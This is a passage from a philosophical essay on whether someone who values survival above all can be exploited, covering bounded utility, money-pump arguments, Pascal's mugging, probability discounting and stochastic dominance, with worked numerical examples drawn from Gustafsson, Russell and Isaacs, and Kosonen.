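Boredom limits the total value of a life only if later years lose their value fast enough. If the second century is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, the fourth a quarter as much, and so on, the total still grows without limit. But if each century is worth half as much as the one before, no life can be worth more than twice its first century.

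*The Lifespan Dilemma* assumes that there is always something new to enjoy, because mathematics and other subjects are inexhaustible. But someone whose mind stays the same size can't keep taking in new things forever. A mind that stores a quadrillion bits, to use a figure from the essay, has at most 2^(1 quadrillion) possible states. The buyer's first trade gives her far more years than that, so she would spend most of her life repeating earlier states. If she places no value on repetition, those years add nothing. The seller can answer by promising that her mind will grow too. Even without that promise, the limit is so high that it would rule out hardly any gamble.

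Time discounting gives a much smaller bound. If a woman values each moment of life less the further away it is, at a steady rate of 1 per cent a year, the total value of T equally good years is proportional to 1 − e^(−T/100), which is the formula above. At that rate, a year that begins 1,000 years from now is worth about 1/22,000 of the coming year.

Two common reasons for discounting the future, that we may not live to see it and that it may turn out badly, can't justify a bound here. The seller has already stated the chance of a long and happy life, so discounting for these reasons would count the same risk twice. To justify a bound, the woman would have to care less about distant years merely because they are distant, even though she knows she will value them fully if she reaches them. She could reply that the person alive then may share none of her memories or values, which gives her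 less reason to care what happens to that person. This would justify a bound if her concern faded quickly enough, but someone who expected to stay much the same would have no such reason.

### A coin toss for immortality

Caplan, the economics blogger who asked in 2008 for the lowest acceptable chance of living forever, returned to the subject in *A Fatal Flip* (2018). He describes a fair coin that gives you healthy immortality if it lands heads and kills you instantly if it lands tails. The expected value of flipping seems infinite, but he suspects that almost no one would do it, and he shudders at the idea himself.

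Someone with 40 years left who refuses the coin flip must think that those years are worth at least half as much as an endless life. Her utility is therefore bounded at a low level. Even if the formula uses 100, she should flip, because she requires only a 33 per cent chance of winning and her chance is 50 per cent. Refusing would be justified only if the number in the formula were below 58.

But Caplan did no survey, and several of his readers disagreed with him. A 25-year-old would flip the coin "pretty easily", and another reader would do it at 90, or perhaps 85. A bounded utility can account for both. With 100 in the formula, anyone with less than 69 years to live should flip. With a smaller number, people should become willing as they get older and have fewer years left.

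The refusals may also have little to do with how much a year of life is worth. Some readers didn't want to outlive everyone they loved, and others worried about leaving their families without support or being unable to die when life became unbearable. Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2008 that perhaps his main reason for hesitating was that the people he cared about would lose more from his death than they would gain from his immortality. A cleaner test would offer long, healthy lives to the whole family and let each person choose when to die.

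Flipping the coin doesn't show that someone's utility is unbounded, either, since a 50 per cent chance is large. A better test is whether there is any chance so small that she would refuse it. Readers of the 2008 post gave their lowest acceptable chances of living forever, among them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05. If they were thinking only of their own years, they valued endless life at 2.5, 10 and 20 times the rest of their natural lives. One reader took the unbounded view and said the answer should be close to zero, because any finite life is insignificant compared with an infinite one. We can't tell from a few blog comments how common each view is. But a person who would refuse a 4 per cent chance of living forever has no reason to give up the rest of her life for a one-in-a-million chance of living for any number of years.

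## Whether unlimited spending on small chances is a money pump

The objection combines two complaints about the endless buyer, that a trader can exploit her and that she spends far too much for what she gets. People use "money pump" for both. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, for example, uses it for anyone who accepts an apparently worthless deal because it offers a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. The term has a narrower meaning in decision theory, and the objection depends on that meaning, because spending a great deal on something you want isn't irrational in itself.

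By Gustafsson's definition, a person is a money pump if she knows in advance which offers a trader will make and still ends up with exactly what she would have had by refusing them all, minus a payment she would rather have kept. The size of the payment doesn't matter, so losing a penny for nothing is enough to make her a money pump, even though she could pay a million dollars for something she prefers to the money without being one.

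One test for a money pump is to offer the buyer the whole series of trades as a single deal. The person with circular preferences would never knowingly pay three dollars for something she already owns, so the trader has to split the deal into steps. If a buyer would knowingly accept the whole deal, she isn't paying because it was split up.

### A thousand sellers

Suppose a woman has $1 million and a thousand sellers visit her in turn. Each honestly offers to raise her survival chance by one in a billion for $1,000, and she knows from the start that all thousand are coming. If she buys from every one of them, she ends up with no money and a survival chance that is higher by

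1,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/1,000,000.

If she values her life at the US government's figure, each increase is worth about 1.4 cents to her, so she refuses all thousand sellers. If she also maximises expected utility, she satisfies all four axioms, and no finite series of trades can money-pump her.

Gustafsson argues that reason can't require a person to lose money in this way, even when the series of offers is infinite. He describes a trader who offers a person some money, then more, and so on without end, but who takes it all back and charges a fee if she accepts every offer. Each offer looks good on its own, but if she expected to accept every later offer, she would see that accepting the first one leads to the fee, and she would refuse it. Wherever she stops, she misses a further gain, but she doesn't pay for something she could have kept for free.

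If the woman gives survival strict priority, she buys from all thousand sellers. She ends up penniless with a survival chance that is higher by one in a million, and she prefers this to keeping her $1 million and her old chance. She would also have accepted the whole package from one seller for $1 million. Nobody was offering her the extra chance for free, so she is not a money pump. The fourth step of the objection, that anyone who pays without limit for less and less is a money pump, is therefore false in her case.

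A more complex series of trades would not exploit her either. Her ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, so learning how a gamble is turning out does not make her want to abandon the plan she ranked highest at the start. She never prefers a plan that leaves her with her original prospect minus a payment to a plan of refusing to trade. Gustafsson cites a similar result by Kacper Kowalczyk for a rule that compares prospects by their worst possible outcomes first. The rule violates continuity, but no trader can use it to impose a sure loss on someone who follows it.

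### How a softer rule can be exploited

Strict priority loses this protection if a defender softens it by telling the woman to ignore very small differences in risk. As in the earlier example, she can then prefer a concert to a film, the film to an evening at home, and the evening at home to the concert. A trader can exploit this cycle even if the woman looks ahead.

Suppose she has a ticket for the concert and must carry out whichever plan she ends up with. The trader tells her he will make up to three offers.

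1. He will leave her alone if she pays him a dollar.
2. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange the concert for the film.
3. If she refuses that too, he will offer to exchange the concert for the evening at home.

She works backwards from the third offer, which she would accept because she prefers the evening at home to the concert. So if she reaches the second offer, she is in effect choosing between the film and the evening at home, and she would take the film. That makes the first offer a choice between the film and the concert minus a dollar, and she pays the dollar. She could have kept her ticket for free by refusing all three offers, but she knows she wouldn't refuse them all.

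Gustafsson devised this kind of pump with Wlodek Rabinowicz. It gives defenders of strict priority a reason not to relax the rule, even though the strict version is harder to follow.

### Almost a money pump

Strict priority violates only the continuity axiom, which is also the only axiom for which Gustafsson lacks a full money-pump argument. He offers what he calls "almost a money-pump argument", using two cases that are easy to apply to survival.

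In the first case, a woman is certain to die and wants to leave $1,000 to her niece, but she would rather have any chance of living than leave the money. A seller offers her a chance of a cure for $1,000. If the cure would cost him $10 million to provide, a one-in-a-billion chance costs him a cent on average, and a one-in-a-trillion chance a thousandth of a cent. She pays the same $1,000 however small he makes the chance. In the second case, a woman is almost certain to live and pays a fixed sum to remove the remaining risk, however small.

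In both cases the trader gets a fixed payment and can make the probability of having to give anything in return as small as he likes. The buyer still gets that small chance, though, so the ban on paying for what you could keep for free does not apply. Gustafsson therefore needs a further principle, which is roughly that a rational person doesn't pay a fixed amount for a prospect that is arbitrarily likely to leave her with exactly what she would have had anyway, minus the payment. He grants that this may not be as plausible as the original ban, but he still finds it compelling.

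A defender can reply that a one-in-a-trillion chance is close to no chance only in probability. The dying woman ranks the two far apart, because no sum of money makes up the difference. Gustafsson considers a similar reply. He says that someone who prefers one outcome to another by an infinite amount should presumably pay any finite sum for a slightly better chance of it, which seems fanatical. But he adds in a note that an infinite difference may be what could justify paying, and that his argument seems compelling for people who have no rationally permissible differences of that kind.

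A defender of strict priority believes that the difference between life and death is of that kind. The near-pump is compelling only if she is wrong, so it can't be used to show that she is. To refute her, the objector needs a separate reason to think nobody can rationally care infinitely more about one thing than another. The gambles discussed earlier, which trade a few years of life for a few more, are a better place to look for one.

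### Swapping a good chance for a poor one

If living forever has infinite utility, and the woman uses neither surreal numbers nor a tie-breaking rule, she values every chance of it equally. She therefore has no reason to refuse to trade a 90 per cent chance for a one-in-a-million chance, and she may give up nearly all her chance of survival for nothing. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) attributes this result to the number system, not to infinite value itself.

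Just as strangely, she is indifferent between keeping her savings and throwing them away as long as she has some chance of living forever, because infinity minus $1,000 is still infinity. She therefore doesn't count as a money pump in the strict sense. Gustafsson applies the term only to people who would rather keep the payment, since it isn't irrational to lose money you don't care about.

We can make her care by adding that she prefers more money when her chance of living forever stays the same. She then prefers a 90 per cent chance to a 90 per cent chance minus a dollar. But she is still indifferent between either of these and a one-in-a-million chance, because all three have infinite expected utility. A trader can swap her 90 per cent chance for the one-in-a-million chance at no charge, and then sell the 90 per cent chance back to her for a dollar. She ends up with the same 90 per cent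 chance she started with and one dollar less.

She is indifferent to each trade, so she doesn't have to accept either one. A trader may be able to pump her, but he can't count on it. Losing the dollar is also a smaller danger than the possibility that the trader leaves after the first exchange.

With surreal numbers, she refuses the exchange but, like the buyer with strict priority, buys from all thousand sellers.

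### Paying to draw again

A genuine money pump works against a buyer who thinks the value of life grows without limit as life gets longer. Suppose she values every year equally and has a ticket for a lottery like the coin-flipping game described earlier, which gives her 2^n years if the first heads comes on flip n. Each prize has probability 1/2^n, so it adds one year to the lottery's expected value. There are infinitely many prizes, so the expected value is infinite and she prefers the ticket to any finite lifespan.

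A seller tells her that after the draw he will offer her a fresh ticket for the same kind of lottery, in exchange for the lifespan she has drawn and one year of whatever she draws next. Suppose she draws 16 years. The first twenty prizes alone contribute 20 years to the new lottery's expected value, or 19 after the fee, so she accepts. She would also accept if she had drawn 2^20 years (just over a million), although her chance of drawing anything longer the second time would be about one in a million.

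She knows before the first draw that she will accept the trade whatever the result, so her plan gives her a single draw from the lottery, minus a year. Walking away from the seller would give her the same chances and let her keep the year. If he had asked her before the draw to exchange her ticket for an identical one minus a year, she would have refused. This is a money pump in the strict sense, and it takes only one trade.

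Looking ahead doesn't protect her, because she makes her only decision after the draw, but it does limit how often the seller can charge her. If she knows that he will offer ten redraws, she can see that she will give up the first nine results anyway, so she pays only for the tenth. But he can ask for all her savings for the tenth, and she will pay as long as her savings add only a finite amount to the value of any lifespan.

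Russell and Isaacs illustrate the problem with Lin, who values money in proportion to its amount and has a ticket for a lottery with prizes of 2^n dollars. Someone in Long Beach offers her an identical ticket plus $100 in exchange for hers. The round trip costs only $50, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still undrawn, and she values it above $116 or any other sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. The same thing would have happened whatever the other ticket had won.

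Lin could avoid that loss by predicting it and staying at home. In a second version, the other person is coming to see her. He will tell her what her ticket has won, then offer to swap it for an identical undrawn ticket if she also pays him $100. Lin can predict that she will accept the swap, whatever her ticket has won, and end up with an undrawn ticket and $100 less. She therefore pays $50 to avoid the meeting, although she could have met him and kept her ticket for free.

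### Why the redraw works

Russell and Isaacs trace the problem to a principle that the economist and statistician Leonard Savage made a foundation of decision theory. Under this principle, if you would prefer one option to another whatever the answer to some question is, you should prefer it before you know the answer. Savage's principle covers questions with finitely many possible answers, and Russell and Isaacs extend it to questions with infinitely many, such as how many flips the coin will take. The woman with the lifespan lottery violates the extended principle because she will prefer the second ticket minus a year whatever she learns about her first ticket, but beforehand she prefers the first.

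They also point out that such a person has reason to ignore good advice. Suppose a friend with the same values has seen the result of the first draw and can't reveal it, but can recommend keeping the ticket or exchanging it. The friend will recommend the exchange whatever the result. The woman should reject this recommendation, even though her friend knows more than she does.

The redraw still works if each extra year is worth less to her than the one before, as long as the total has no limit, because the seller can use longer lifespans as prizes. Beckstead and Thomas show how to build such a lottery for anyone who is reckless in their sense. The seller starts with any lifespan and finds a longer one such that she prefers a 1/2 chance of it to the first for certain. He then finds a still longer one such that she prefers a 1/4 chance of it to the second for certain, and so on, halving the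 chance each time. If she accepts transitivity and a weak dominance principle, she must prefer the resulting lottery to every lifespan it could give her. The construction does not assume expected utility theory.

A limit on the value of life prevents the loss. Under the formula used earlier, another T years are worth 1 − e^(−T/100), and the lottery is worth about as much to her as 7 years for certain. She would pay a small fee to draw again if she got 2 or 4 years, but she would keep 8 years or more. So she pays only after a bad draw, and she gets a better prospect in return.

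Strict priority can pass this test too. Russell and Isaacs prove that a person's preferences satisfy their extended principle exactly when she ranks prospects as if each outcome had a list of bounded values, with the first taking strict priority over the second, and so on. A ranking that puts survival first and everything else second has this form if the value of everything else is bounded. So a buyer who gives up everything for any increase in her chance of survival can be immune to a pump that works against someone who places no limit on the value of a longer life.

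### Ways out of the lottery

The woman could bind herself before the draw to keep whatever she gets, perhaps by signing a contract. If the contract is free, she saves her year. But Gustafsson objects that the original problem did not include this option, and that someone could demand something in return for it. If a lawyer wanted half a year of her life for drawing up the contract, she would agree, since losing half a year is better than losing a whole one. She would still lose half a year that she could have kept by refusing the seller's offer.

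She could instead resolve not to draw again. After drawing 16 years, though, she will prefer the new ticket, and she needs a reason to act against that preference. Merely having made a plan doesn't seem to be one. Russell and Isaacs say that this approach amounts to giving up, because it lets decision theory guide her in one special decision and in no others. She could also avoid the loss by changing her preferences so that she no longer wants to draw again, but Gustafsson would count that as evidence that her original preferences were irrational.

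Another defence is that she makes no mistake at any point. She is right to exchange the 16 years when she has drawn them, and her earlier self can't control her later self. Russell and Isaacs find this defence in work by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who think that a person can be rational and still lose out in this situation. Russell and Isaacs reply that if the defence works here, it also works for people who lose money in finite series of trades because they violate independence. A defender of the survival argument may be happy to accept this, since it would answer many money-pump arguments. But she could no longer use those arguments to support expected utility theory, which this version of the survival argument relies on.

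She could also refuse to consider lotteries with infinitely many prizes. Suppose the lottery gives nothing if the coin hasn't landed heads after forty flips. Its expected value is then 40 years. If she must give up one year to redraw, she should do so after getting 32 years or fewer and keep 64 or more. She will sometimes give up a year, but only when doing so improves her prospect. As long as prospects have finitely many outcomes, unbounded utility satisfies all four axioms.

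A person can be unsure which of infinitely many things will happen even though no seller could offer the full lottery. Russell and Isaacs give the example of looking out of a window, since there is no finite list of all the things you might see. Someone who thinks she might live for any number of years, with no maximum, also faces infinitely many possible outcomes. Whether she can be pumped depends on how fast the probabilities fall as the lifespans get longer. If a life twice as long is always less than half as likely by some fixed margin, the expected number of years is finite and she can't be pumped this way.

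Putting a limit on the value of life avoids the pump but also has a drawback. Russell and Isaacs quote Vann McGee's complaint that bounded utility would require you to give up a thousand years of utter happiness, if they were far enough in the future, for a Snickers bar today. They also discuss Methuselah, who says he would prefer any chance of extra life, however small, to a certain dollar if it offered enough years. This preference seems perfectly coherent, but it lets a trader construct a lottery for which Methuselah would stake any finite lifespan. Russell and Isaacs admit they are not sure what to think.

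The pump is therefore a serious argument against unbounded utility, but it leaves open whether we should reject unbounded utility or the extension of Savage's principle to infinitely many answers. It also supports the objection less than it seems to, because the seller profits only because no draw can satisfy the woman, whereas the objection was about someone who pays for ever smaller increases in her chance of survival. The example of the thousand sellers tests that case directly, and the buyer with strict priority is not pumped.

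### Spending everything without being a pump

The objector can drop the term "money pump" and object only to the cost. A woman who spends $1 million on a one-in-a-million chance, worth $14.20 at the government's figure, has made a terrible bargain by most people's standards.

This complaint assumes that survival has only finite value relative to other goods, which a defender of strict priority denies. The objector can't name anything the buyer herself would rather have had. He can only list what she gave up and ask whether she really considers it less important than one chance in a million. Like the example of crossing the street to save a dollar, this question tests her sincerity but can't show that she is inconsistent.

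One can also accept the buyer's aim but argue that unlimited spending on tiny chances would be a poor way to pursue it.

### Money also buys safety

A person who cares only about survival could spend $1,000 on a medical examination, better tyres, or a move away from a dangerous road. If each one-in-a-million increase in her survival chance still costs $14.20, then $1,000 buys an increase of about 70 in a million, which is 70,000 times what each of the thousand sellers offers. She should buy the largest increase per dollar first, and the thousand sellers come near the bottom of her list.

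She also shouldn't spend her last dollar on a tiny chance, because poverty is dangerous. She will need food and heating next winter, and perhaps a doctor. In the cryonics exchange where the magic bean example came up, the sceptic asked whether a believer should spend every available dollar on being frozen. One defender answered that this would be a mistake if spending the money on other things would improve their chances more.

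Economists apply similar reasoning to regulation. An expensive safety rule leaves people with less money, and people with less money spend less on their own safety, so a rule that costs enough can cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose that people spend ten cents of every extra dollar on safety and that it takes $14.2 million of such spending to prevent one death. Taking $142 million away from them then causes one death:

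$142 million × 0.10 = $14.2 million.

On these assumptions, a rule that costs $200 million for each death it prevents does more harm than good, even if saving lives is all that matters. The true figure is hard to estimate. Poorer people die younger on average, but that is partly because illness makes people poor.

The same calculation works for one person. If a woman spends a tenth of her money on safety, paying $1,000 to one of the thousand sellers takes $100 from her other safety spending. That $100 would have raised her chance of survival by about 7 in a million, roughly 7,000 times the one in a billion she gets from the seller, so the purchase makes her less likely to survive overall.

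This is a strong reply to the claim that the buyer will pay for smaller and smaller chances until she has nothing left. It also damages the survival argument, whose conclusion is that she should pay for tiny chances whatever else the money could buy. Even someone who gives survival strict priority must reject that conclusion if the money could buy a bigger chance of survival.

But she still spends nothing on anything else for its own sake. She turns down a tiny chance only when the money would do more for her survival elsewhere. Once she has bought all the better safety measures and set aside what she needs to stay out of danger, she pays any money left over to the thousand sellers.

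### Bets that exclude one another

Some chances of survival rule out others. In *How is cryo different from Pascal's mugging*, an online discussion, someone asks why people take cryonics more seriously than Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your money and promises an enormous reward, with no evidence. Both offer a small chance of something extremely valuable at a fairly low cost.

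One answer is that you might meet any number of muggers, and if you pay one, you should probably pay many, whereas cryonics is a single bet because you can't send your one body to several places. On this view, if the muggers, or the gods in Pascal's wager, each demanded that you deal with nobody else, it would be unclear which to choose, and you would be less likely to choose the right one.

This limits how many of the thousand sellers the woman can buy from. If each offered to preserve her body by a different method, she could choose only one. Someone who gives survival strict priority would choose the method most likely to work and turn down the other 999 sellers.

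It sets no limit on the price, though. If that one method cost her entire savings, she would pay. The company could also divide the purchase into small improvements, such as a better tank, a faster ambulance and a second power supply, and charge $1,000 for each. Every improvement would raise the chance that the one bet succeeds, so she could keep buying them. Many ways of staying alive, such as installing a smoke alarm and getting a blood test, also don't exclude one another.

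### Offers that are probably false

The example assumed that all thousand sellers were honest, but real sellers may not be. If a woman is known to pay $1,000 for any chance of survival, people with nothing to sell will make her offers too. Suppose only one of the thousand sellers is genuine and she can't tell which. Each offer then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising her survival chance by one in a billion, for an expected increase of one in a trillion. Buying from all of them still costs $1 million but raises her survival chance by only one in a billion.

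The problem is worse if sellers compete by promising longer lives. A bigger promise is more likely to be false, because a fraud can promise any length of life while an honest seller can promise only what he can deliver. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes a rule that applies this reasoning to promises and threats that affect other people. The rule sets the probability that someone can affect 10^n people at roughly 1 in 10^n, so a mugger gains nothing by raising the number. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* proposes a similar rule to limit an agent's losses.

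Suppose the woman thinks a promise of 100 extra years has a one in a million chance of being kept. Its expected value is 0.0001 years, or about 53 minutes. If she lowers the probability in proportion to the length of the promise, a promise of a million years has a one in ten billion chance and is also worth 53 minutes. A seller then can't raise the price she will pay by promising more, even if she values every year equally and without limit.

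This works only if the probability falls fast enough as the promise gets longer. If a promise of a hundred times as many years is a tenth as likely to be true, its expected value is ten times as great, and the seller can get any price he wants by promising more. But a probability that falls fast enough to prevent this also makes a true offer very hard to believe. Under the woman's rule, a promise of a trillion years has a probability of 1 in 10^16. To think it as likely as not, she would need evidence about 10^16 times as likely to appear if the promise were true as if it were false. If a laboratory did discover how to keep people alive that long, she might die before it could persuade her.

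Suspicion about sellers is also irrelevant when the odds are known, as in the Lifespan Dilemma and the devil's trades, where the chances are given and nobody is lying. In other cases suspicion lowers the probability, but under strict priority that doesn't weaken the reason to pay. A woman who thinks there is only one chance in a trillion that a caller can help her has the same reason to pay him as if she thought the chance were higher. She can refuse him if the money would do more for her safety elsewhere, or if paying would attract so many frauds that she couldn't afford a genuine treatment when one appeared.

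## Ignoring tiny chances, and what that costs

Another answer to the survival argument is that sensible people ignore very small chances. Under this policy, called probability discounting, a woman who treats every probability below some threshold as zero can turn away all thousand sellers of one-in-a-billion chances, however much she wants to live. Unlike a limit on utility, the policy lets her think that a longer life is always better, without limit, while not acting on remote chances of getting one.

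The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring tiny chances in the eighteenth century, to explain why nobody would pay an unlimited sum for a lottery whose prize doubles with every coin flip. Kosonen records the thresholds later writers chose. Buffon set his at 1 in 10,000, which he took to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for a man of 47 and a man of 37. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance that a fair coin lands tails fifty times in a row. He thinks a rational person must ignore chances that small, but can set her own threshold within reason. The philosopher Nicholas Smith holds only that she may ignore them. He also lets her set the threshold below every relevant probability when a prospect has finitely many outcomes,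 which would allow the endless buyer to keep buying.

A threshold that rules out only the bad bargains is hard to find. Suppose a woman values every year equally and has 40 good years ahead. Under Monton's threshold, she should still give them up for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of living more than 40 quadrillion years. Under Buffon's, she has no reason to fasten her seat belt, since the chance that it will save her life on any one trip is far below 1 in 10,000.

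### What exactly to ignore

In the simplest version, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, a person ignores every outcome with a probability below the threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and maximises expected utility. But any exact lifespan, such as 14,612 more days, is very unlikely, so if the outcomes were described in enough detail, she would ignore all of them. Grouping outcomes by how much she values them helps only if many lifespans are equally good to her.

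Naive discounting also makes her indifferent to a free one-in-a-billion chance of a cure. She could let the ignored outcomes break ties, but this doesn't solve every case. One of Kosonen's examples, restated in years of life, uses a 3 per cent threshold to keep the numbers simple.

| Outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate death | 49% | 49% |
| 10 more years | 50% | 49% |
| 100 more years | 1% | 2% |

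Treatment B is clearly better, because it differs from treatment A only in shifting one percentage point of probability from 10 years to 100. But a naive discounter ignores the chance of 100 years in both treatments. Treatment A then gives a 50/99 chance of 10 years, for an expected 5.05 years, and treatment B gives a 49/98 chance, for an expected 5 years, so she chooses A.

Tail discounting avoids this mistake. She orders the outcomes from worst to best and cuts 3 per cent of the probability from each end. Both treatments then have 46 percentage points left on death and 48 on ten years of life, so the tie-break correctly favours B.

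Neither version stops a healthy person from buying tiny increases. If a seller raises her survival chance from 80 per cent to 80.0000001 per cent, survival is likely before and after, so she has no unlikely outcome to ignore. If survival matters infinitely to her, she will still pay. To refuse, she has to ignore the possibility that the purchase makes a difference. She might live whether or not she buys, die whether or not she buys, or live only if she buys. The last has a probability of one in a billion, so she can disregard it and keep her money.

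Kosonen calls this state discounting and shows that it can produce circular preferences. Suppose the threshold is 2 per cent and a machine picks a number from 1 to 100.

- **Prospect A** gives 1,000 years if the number is 1 or 2, and death otherwise.
- **Prospect B** gives 10 years for certain.
- **Prospect C** gives 1,000 years if the number is 1, and one year otherwise.

She prefers A to B, because a 2 per cent chance of 1,000 years is worth 20 years. She prefers B to C, because she ignores the 1 per cent chance that C does better. But she also prefers C to A. A does better than C only if the number is 2, a chance she ignores, while C gives her an extra year if the number is anything from 3 to 100. A trader can exploit this cycle just as he exploited the woman with the concert ticket. Kosonen examines two ways of removing the cycle from a single set of options, but each violates some other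 basic principle.

### A thousand small treatments

Suppose a woman with a year to live can have a thousand different treatments. Each has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of curing her, which would give her another 40 years, and costs her an hour of discomfort. On average, one treatment gains her about 35 hours of life. If her threshold is 1 in 1,000, she ignores them all. Yet the chance that at least one of the thousand would work is

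1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5 per cent. She has given up 3.8 years of expected life to avoid six weeks of discomfort.

Small dangers add up in the same way. If Buffon's 56-year-old ignores a 1-in-10,000 risk of death every day for a year, he runs a total risk of about 3.6 per cent.

A rule based on her total chance of a cure also has a strange effect. After ten treatments her chance is just under 0.1 per cent, so she still counts it as zero. The eleventh takes it to 0.11 per cent, above the threshold, and is worth 16 days of life to her. In general, someone with a threshold will pay a fixed sum to raise a chance from just below it to just above it, however small the increase. Kosonen describes a near-pump based on this, but doesn't find it very worrying, because the buyer does get a slightly better chance. A vague threshold, or a rule that also shrinks probabilities just above it,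 would make the jump in value more gradual.

### Where a plan begins and ends

Isaacs raises a related objection, and Monton and Smith reply that a person should judge similar choices together. As a single plan, the thousand treatments offer a 9.5 per cent chance, so the woman should have them. This approach also gives a sensible result for the thousand sellers, since their offers add up to a chance of only one in a million.

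But she then needs to know which choices belong to the plan. If only nine treatments exist, the whole plan falls below her threshold and she should refuse them all, but if eleven exist, she should start. So whether she should have a treatment today depends on what the clinic will offer next month, even though each treatment works or fails independently of the others.

Similarity doesn't settle which choices she should group together either. Seat belts, smoke alarms and blood tests also have small chances of saving her life. If they all belong to one lifelong plan, hardly any chance is small enough to ignore, and a seller can claim that his offer belongs to the plan too. If she gives survival strict priority and enough sellers come, she will again keep buying without end. If she groups fewer choices together, she will turn down useful treatments more often.

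She could evaluate together whatever she can settle in a single decision, such as signing up for the whole course of treatment. The clinic could then change what is rational for her just by selling the treatments separately. Even if she compares complete plans, dropping one of the thousand treatments lowers her chance of a cure by less than 1 in 10,000. If she ignores differences that small, she should drop it and save an hour. The same reasoning applies to each remaining treatment, so she eventually drops them all.

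The problem also arises when several people act separately. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it, though together they would probably succeed. If every operator ignores her own tiny chance, nobody fires. If each operator also considers what the others could do, she should fire when there are many systems but not when hers is the only one.

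### The Independence Money Pump

Judging choices together doesn't protect her from what Kosonen calls the Independence Money Pump, which adapts one of Gustafsson's.

Suppose a dying woman has a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and values every year of life equally. She has a free place in a draw for a drug that would give her exactly ten more years, and her chance of winning is 1 in 500. If she loses, she dies and her money goes to her niece, so she doesn't want to waste any. A trader tells her he will make up to two offers.

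1. Before the draw, he will leave her alone if she pays him $100.
2. If she refuses and then wins the drug, he will offer to swap it for an experimental one, which has a one-in-five chance of giving her 100 more years and otherwise kills her at once.

She works backwards from the second offer. She would accept that swap, because a one-in-five chance is far above her threshold and is worth 20 years to her, while the drug she would be holding is worth ten.

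So if she refuses to pay the $100, she is in effect entering a draw for the experimental drug. Her chance of getting the 100 years is then

1/500 × 1/5 = 1/2,500,

which is below her threshold, so she counts it as nothing. If she pays, she keeps a 1-in-500 chance of ten years. That is above her threshold and worth about a week of life. She thinks a week is worth more than $100, so she pays.

She could have kept the same 1-in-500 chance and her $100 by refusing both offers. This is a money pump in the strict sense. Someone who maximised expected utility would value the route to the experimental drug at about two weeks of life, refuse to pay, and swap if she won.

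The pump works because the woman's preferences violate independence. She prefers the experimental drug to the ten-year drug, but she prefers the ten-year drug when she has only a 1-in-500 chance of getting either. Her chance of benefiting from the experimental drug then falls below the threshold, while her chance of benefiting from the ten-year drug stays above it. State and tail discounting have the same problem as naive discounting.

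### Can she avoid paying?

She could stop looking ahead and choose what seems best at each moment. She would then refuse to pay the $100, thinking she was keeping her chance of the ten-year drug. But the trader can reverse the order. Suppose she starts with a 1-in-500 chance of receiving the experimental drug. He sells her a place in the ten-year draw for $100, and she buys it because she treats her present chance as zero. If she wins, he offers her the experimental drug in exchange, and she accepts, so she has paid $100 for the prospect she started with.

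A short-sighted discounter can even end up pursuing the tiny chances she meant to ignore. In another of Kosonen's examples, the agent's threshold is just below 1 per cent. She takes a 1 per cent chance of $10, stakes her winnings on a 1 per cent chance of $10,000, and then stakes those winnings on a 1 per cent chance of $10 million. Each bet's chance of winning is above her threshold, but her chance of winning all three is one in a million.

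Or she could make a plan and stick to it. In the original pump, she would resolve to keep the ten-year drug if she won it, and the trader would get nothing. It is not absurd to prefer a sure ten years to a one-in-five chance of 100. But the same strategy has terrible results when the tiny chance is of something bad.

Suppose someone offers a dollar to a woman who ignores tiny chances. There is a 1-in-500 chance that, to collect it, she will have to swallow a pill that has a 49 per cent chance of killing her. She could refuse the pill and leave with nothing. If she plans to swallow it, her overall risk of death is 0.49/500, or 0.098 per cent, which she ignores, so she treats the dollar as certain. If she plans to refuse, she has a 0.2 per cent chance of getting no dollar, which is too large for her to ignore. She therefore prefers to plan on swallowing the pill. If she sticks to her plans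 and the pill is required, she will take a 49 per cent risk of death for a dollar. Kosonen thinks no reasonable theory recommends that. Even if she didn't stick to her plans, she would bind herself in advance to swallow the pill if she could.

Kosonen also considers policies that forbid certain results. One of them, self-regulation, forbids a choice if the woman's later preferences would lead her from it to a plan she now rejects. In the pump, paying and refusing both lead to such plans, so the policy doesn't help her choose. A rule against paying for what she could keep for free would save her $100, but Kosonen describes other offers in which someone who follows this rule pays twice as much as she needs to. A broader rule covers those offers too, but the trader can get round it by slightly changing the chance he leaves her with, so that she isn't paying for exactly what she had.

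The woman might object that she never really had the option of keeping her place for free, because she knew she would accept the swap. Kosonen replies that the woman's own preferences ruled this option out, and the money pump is an argument against those preferences.

So a buyer who ignores chances below a threshold to avoid unlimited spending can still be exploited, while a buyer who gives survival strict priority satisfies independence and is safe from this pump. That doesn't make the second buyer wiser, since she lost $1 million to the thousand sellers and the first lost $100 to the trader. But an objector who condemns the endless buyer because she can be money-pumped can't consistently recommend a threshold instead. Kosonen concludes that the pump greatly weakens probability discounting as a theory of rational choice. It does less damage to a rough habit of ignoring tiny chances, since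 a person can make exceptions to a habit.

### Rejecting only what is clearly worse

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a rule without a threshold: reject an option only if another stochastically dominates it. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, a 2 per cent chance of 40 more years dominates a 1 per cent chance at the same price. But if someone can spend $1,000 on a one-in-a-billion chance of survival, neither buying the chance nor keeping the money dominates the other. Buying makes survival slightly more likely, while keeping the money leaves the person richer whether they live or die, so the rule permits either choice.

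On its own, this rule is far too permissive. It would also let a dying woman refuse a 99 per cent chance of 40 more years to leave her niece an extra dollar. Tarsney answers that people are usually uncertain about much that their choice doesn't affect. Someone choosing a pension fund, for example, cares about her total wealth at retirement, which also depends on her other assets. With enough of this background uncertainty, an option with a higher expected value dominates one with a lower expected value, though this happens less easily when the advantage depends on a tiny chance of a huge prize.

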